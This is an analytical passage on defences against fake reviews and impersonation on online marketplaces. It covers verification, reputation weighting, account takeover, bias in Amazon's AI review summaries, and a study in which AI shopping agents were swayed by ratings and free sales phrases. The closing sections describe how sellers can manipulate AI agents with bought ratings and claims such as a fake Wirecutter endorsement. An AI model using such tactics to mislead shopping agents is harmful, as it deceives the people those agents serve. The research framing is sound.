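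Requiring a verified purchase deters fake reviews less when the product is cheap. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) cites the founder of Fakespot, a review-checking service, who said that the main buyers of fake reviews sell products for about $15 to $40. An e-book can cost far less. Amazon pays self-publishing authors 35% of the price of its cheapest e-books, so an author who refunds a reviewer for a 99-cent book loses about 64 cents. At that price, requiring a purchase is little better than letting anyone post. The requirement also excludes honest reviewers who received the product as a gift or bought it in a shop.

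A minimum account age forces attackers to wait or buy older accounts. A broker can open 1,000 accounts today and use them next year, with AI keeping them active in the meantime. Age limits work best against sudden attacks, such as a burst of one-star reviews from accounts opened that morning. Honest newcomers must wait just as long, and Friedman and Resnick call time-consuming registration wasteful because nobody benefits from the time newcomers give up.

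Weighting reviews by the reviewer's history gives more influence to people with long, reliable records. Suppose a product has 50 genuine reviews averaging 3 stars and its seller adds 20 five-star fakes from new accounts. A simple average rises to 3.6. If each review from a new account counts a tenth as much, and the genuine reviewers are all established, the average rises only to 3.1. The seller would then need 200 fakes to reach 3.6.

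Attackers can respond by building accounts with good histories. If the site measures reliability by agreement with other reviewers, a language model can read the existing reviews of popular products and post something close to the average. If only verified purchases count towards a history, each review added to it costs money again. Weighting reviews by reviewer history therefore works much better alongside purchase verification than as a substitute for it.

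Deposits put an attacker's own money at risk, but only if the marketplace catches the fraud. They suit sellers better than reviewers, because few people would pay a deposit to write a review. Holding back a new seller's first payments has much the same effect without requiring cash in advance, but it hurts honest sellers who need the money to buy stock.

With identity checks, an attacker needs a real person for each account. Criminals already pay people to register in their own names, so checks raise the price of an account, but attackers can still buy one. If the marketplace allows only one account per person, the price should rise with each purchase, because a broker soon runs out of friends willing to register.

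A site can limit each person to one identity without requiring everyone to reveal who they are. Friedman and Resnick describe "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which a trusted intermediary issues once per person for each site.

1. An author writes a new pen name on a letter and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper.
2. She signs the outside with her real name and sends it to the intermediary.
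3. The intermediary checks that she hasn't asked before, then signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter.
4. She takes the letter out and shows it to the site as proof that her pen name is the only one she has there.

Encryption can do all of this electronically. The intermediary knows that the author has an identifier but not which one, although it might guess if she used it straight away. The scheme would suit pseudonymous authors who don't want to give a platform their legal name. People could still sell their identifiers, but each person would have only one.

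A public warning hurts an attacker only as much as the damaged name was worth. Two early studies that Friedman and Resnick cite suggest that negative comments lowered selling prices on eBay, at least for some products, while positive comments had no clear effect. Warnings depend on the other defences to make accounts hard to replace, because a cheat can abandon a disposable name.

### When the impostor takes a good name

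Friedman and Resnick worried about people who shed a bad reputation. An impersonator takes over a good one without having to earn trust as a newcomer, and the victim's reputation suffers for what the impersonator does. Anyone who disliked *Orca*, the fake album on Emily Portman's pages, would have blamed Portman. Deleting the impersonator's account does them little harm, because they never depended on its record.

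A reputation therefore protects a creator only if the platform ties the name to the person. Verified profiles try to do this with a badge, which is only as reliable as the identity check behind it. In November 2022 Twitter began selling its blue check mark for $8 a month. Someone bought one for an account posing as the drugmaker Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free, and the real company had to apologise. The $8 was an entry fee, but a trivial one for someone impersonating a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. YouTube's face-matching scheme, which requires an identity document, is much closer to a real check.

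However carefully a platform verifies creators, a badge helps only if people look for it, and someone who hears a song in a playlist may never open the artist's profile. A missing badge also proves little, because many genuine creators don't have one. Verification can do more when a platform uses it to control uploads, as Spotify does for artists who choose to approve each release.

Account takeover gets around reputation systems because the thief inherits the account's badge, followers and history. In March 2023, attackers took over the YouTube channel Linus Tech Tips, which had about 15 million subscribers, and broadcast cryptocurrency scams on it. Linus Sebastian, who founded the channel, said an employee had opened a malicious file disguised as a sponsorship offer. The attackers copied the data that kept the employee signed in, so they didn't need a password or a second login code.

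AI makes convincing fake sponsorship offers easier to write, so creators should expect more of them. Platforms could limit the damage by requiring users to log in again before they change a channel's name or payment details. They could also treat an old account that suddenly behaves differently as a new one until its owner confirms the change. This would sometimes delay honest creators who had bought a new computer or started covering a new subject.

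Strict checks can shut out newcomers altogether when they require a trademark, press coverage or a large following, which creators acquire only after succeeding. Even Jane Friedman, who was already well known in publishing, could not meet Amazon's request for a trademark. Much lighter requirements can also put people off. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, from the Community Data Science Collective, describes a study of 136 wikis (sites that readers can edit) that began requiring people to log in. The change deterred many bad contributions, but most of those it deterred were good.

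Platforms can reduce this burden by strictly checking only uploads that could harm someone. A singer who uploads under a new name impersonates nobody, so the platform could publish the song after light checks. An upload under a name that already has listeners needs proof of permission. Unknown singers could then start freely, though an impostor might register a singer's name on a new service before the singer joins it.

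### When software reads the reviews

Shoppers increasingly see an AI summary of the reviews before the reviews themselves. Amazon introduced its version in August 2023. According to Zhai and Ching, its software first finds the themes that reviewers mention most often, then classifies the tone of the reviews that mention them. A small language model turns the result into a paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the common themes don't affect the summary.

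Fake reviews have an advantage when reviews are grouped by theme, because recruited reviewers tend to praise general merits while real customers have more varied experiences. In a set of older Amazon reviews, Zhai and Ching found that suspected fakes were longer than authentic reviews, averaging 61 words against 45, and more similar to each other. A common method for grouping reviews by theme placed 50% of the suspected fakes in a group, compared with 42% of the authentic reviews.

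They then collected 16,921 products from Amazon's search results in September 2025. They couldn't see which reviews were fake, so they compared groups of products that probably had different amounts of them. One comparison treated goods sold by Amazon itself as the cleaner group, because Amazon rarely buys reviews for them. Another used grades from RateBud, a website that rates the credibility of a product's reviews. Among products with similar ratings on the same page of search results, the summaries were more positive for the suspicious ones. The gap between goods sold by Amazon and the rest disappeared above $100, where bought reviews are expensive, which supports the idea that fake reviews cause the gap.

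Zhai and Ching compared sales ranks from 2022 to 2024, before and after the summaries appeared. Relative to other products, goods sold by Amazon fell about 10% in the rankings, and products with suspicious reviews rose about 20%. The groups' sales ranks had followed similar trends before the summaries.

The evidence on themes and tone is stronger than the evidence on sales. Shoppers already trusted goods sold by Amazon, so a summary may have helped less familiar sellers more, whether or not they had cheated. RateBud's grades also depend partly on the text of the reviews, so the products it distrusts would be expected to have repetitive ones. Summarizing only verified-purchase reviews wouldn't remove the bias, since most recruited reviewers have that label. Amazon could instead leave suspicious reviews out of the summary, which would harm an honest reviewer flagged by mistake far less than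 deleting the review.

AI shopping agents, which choose products on a person's behalf, may rely on ratings even more than human shoppers do. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 language models on a mock shopping site, where they chose between pairs of similar products in more than 80,000 trials. The ratings in each pair differed by at most half a star out of five. For 14 of the models, a higher rating raised the chance of choosing a product by roughly 30 to 80 percentage points (62 for GPT-5). Thirty people who saw the same pairs favoured the higher-rated product by only 5 points, which could have been chance.

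Larger gaps in ratings had little additional effect, so the models seem to have responded mainly to which product was rated higher, not by how much. When Cherep and colleagues told the models that the user gave little weight to other customers' opinions, the models paid less attention to ratings and more to price. Simple sales phrases, which a seller can add for free, also swayed the models. The most effective one claimed that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site.

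Most of the experiment's trials used the products' real ratings, so the higher-rated product may have looked better in other ways, although people who saw the same pages showed little preference for it. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be harder to sway.

Bought reviews become much more profitable if AI agents do the shopping instead of people. Suppose a $33 product has 100 reviews averaging 4.3 and a rival averages 4.4. Raising the product's average to 4.5 takes 40 five-star reviews, which cost about $760 at $19 each. If 100 people then choose between the two, the higher rating brings the seller about five extra sales, worth $90 at $18 each. If 100 agents like GPT-5 choose instead, it brings about 62, worth more than $1,100.
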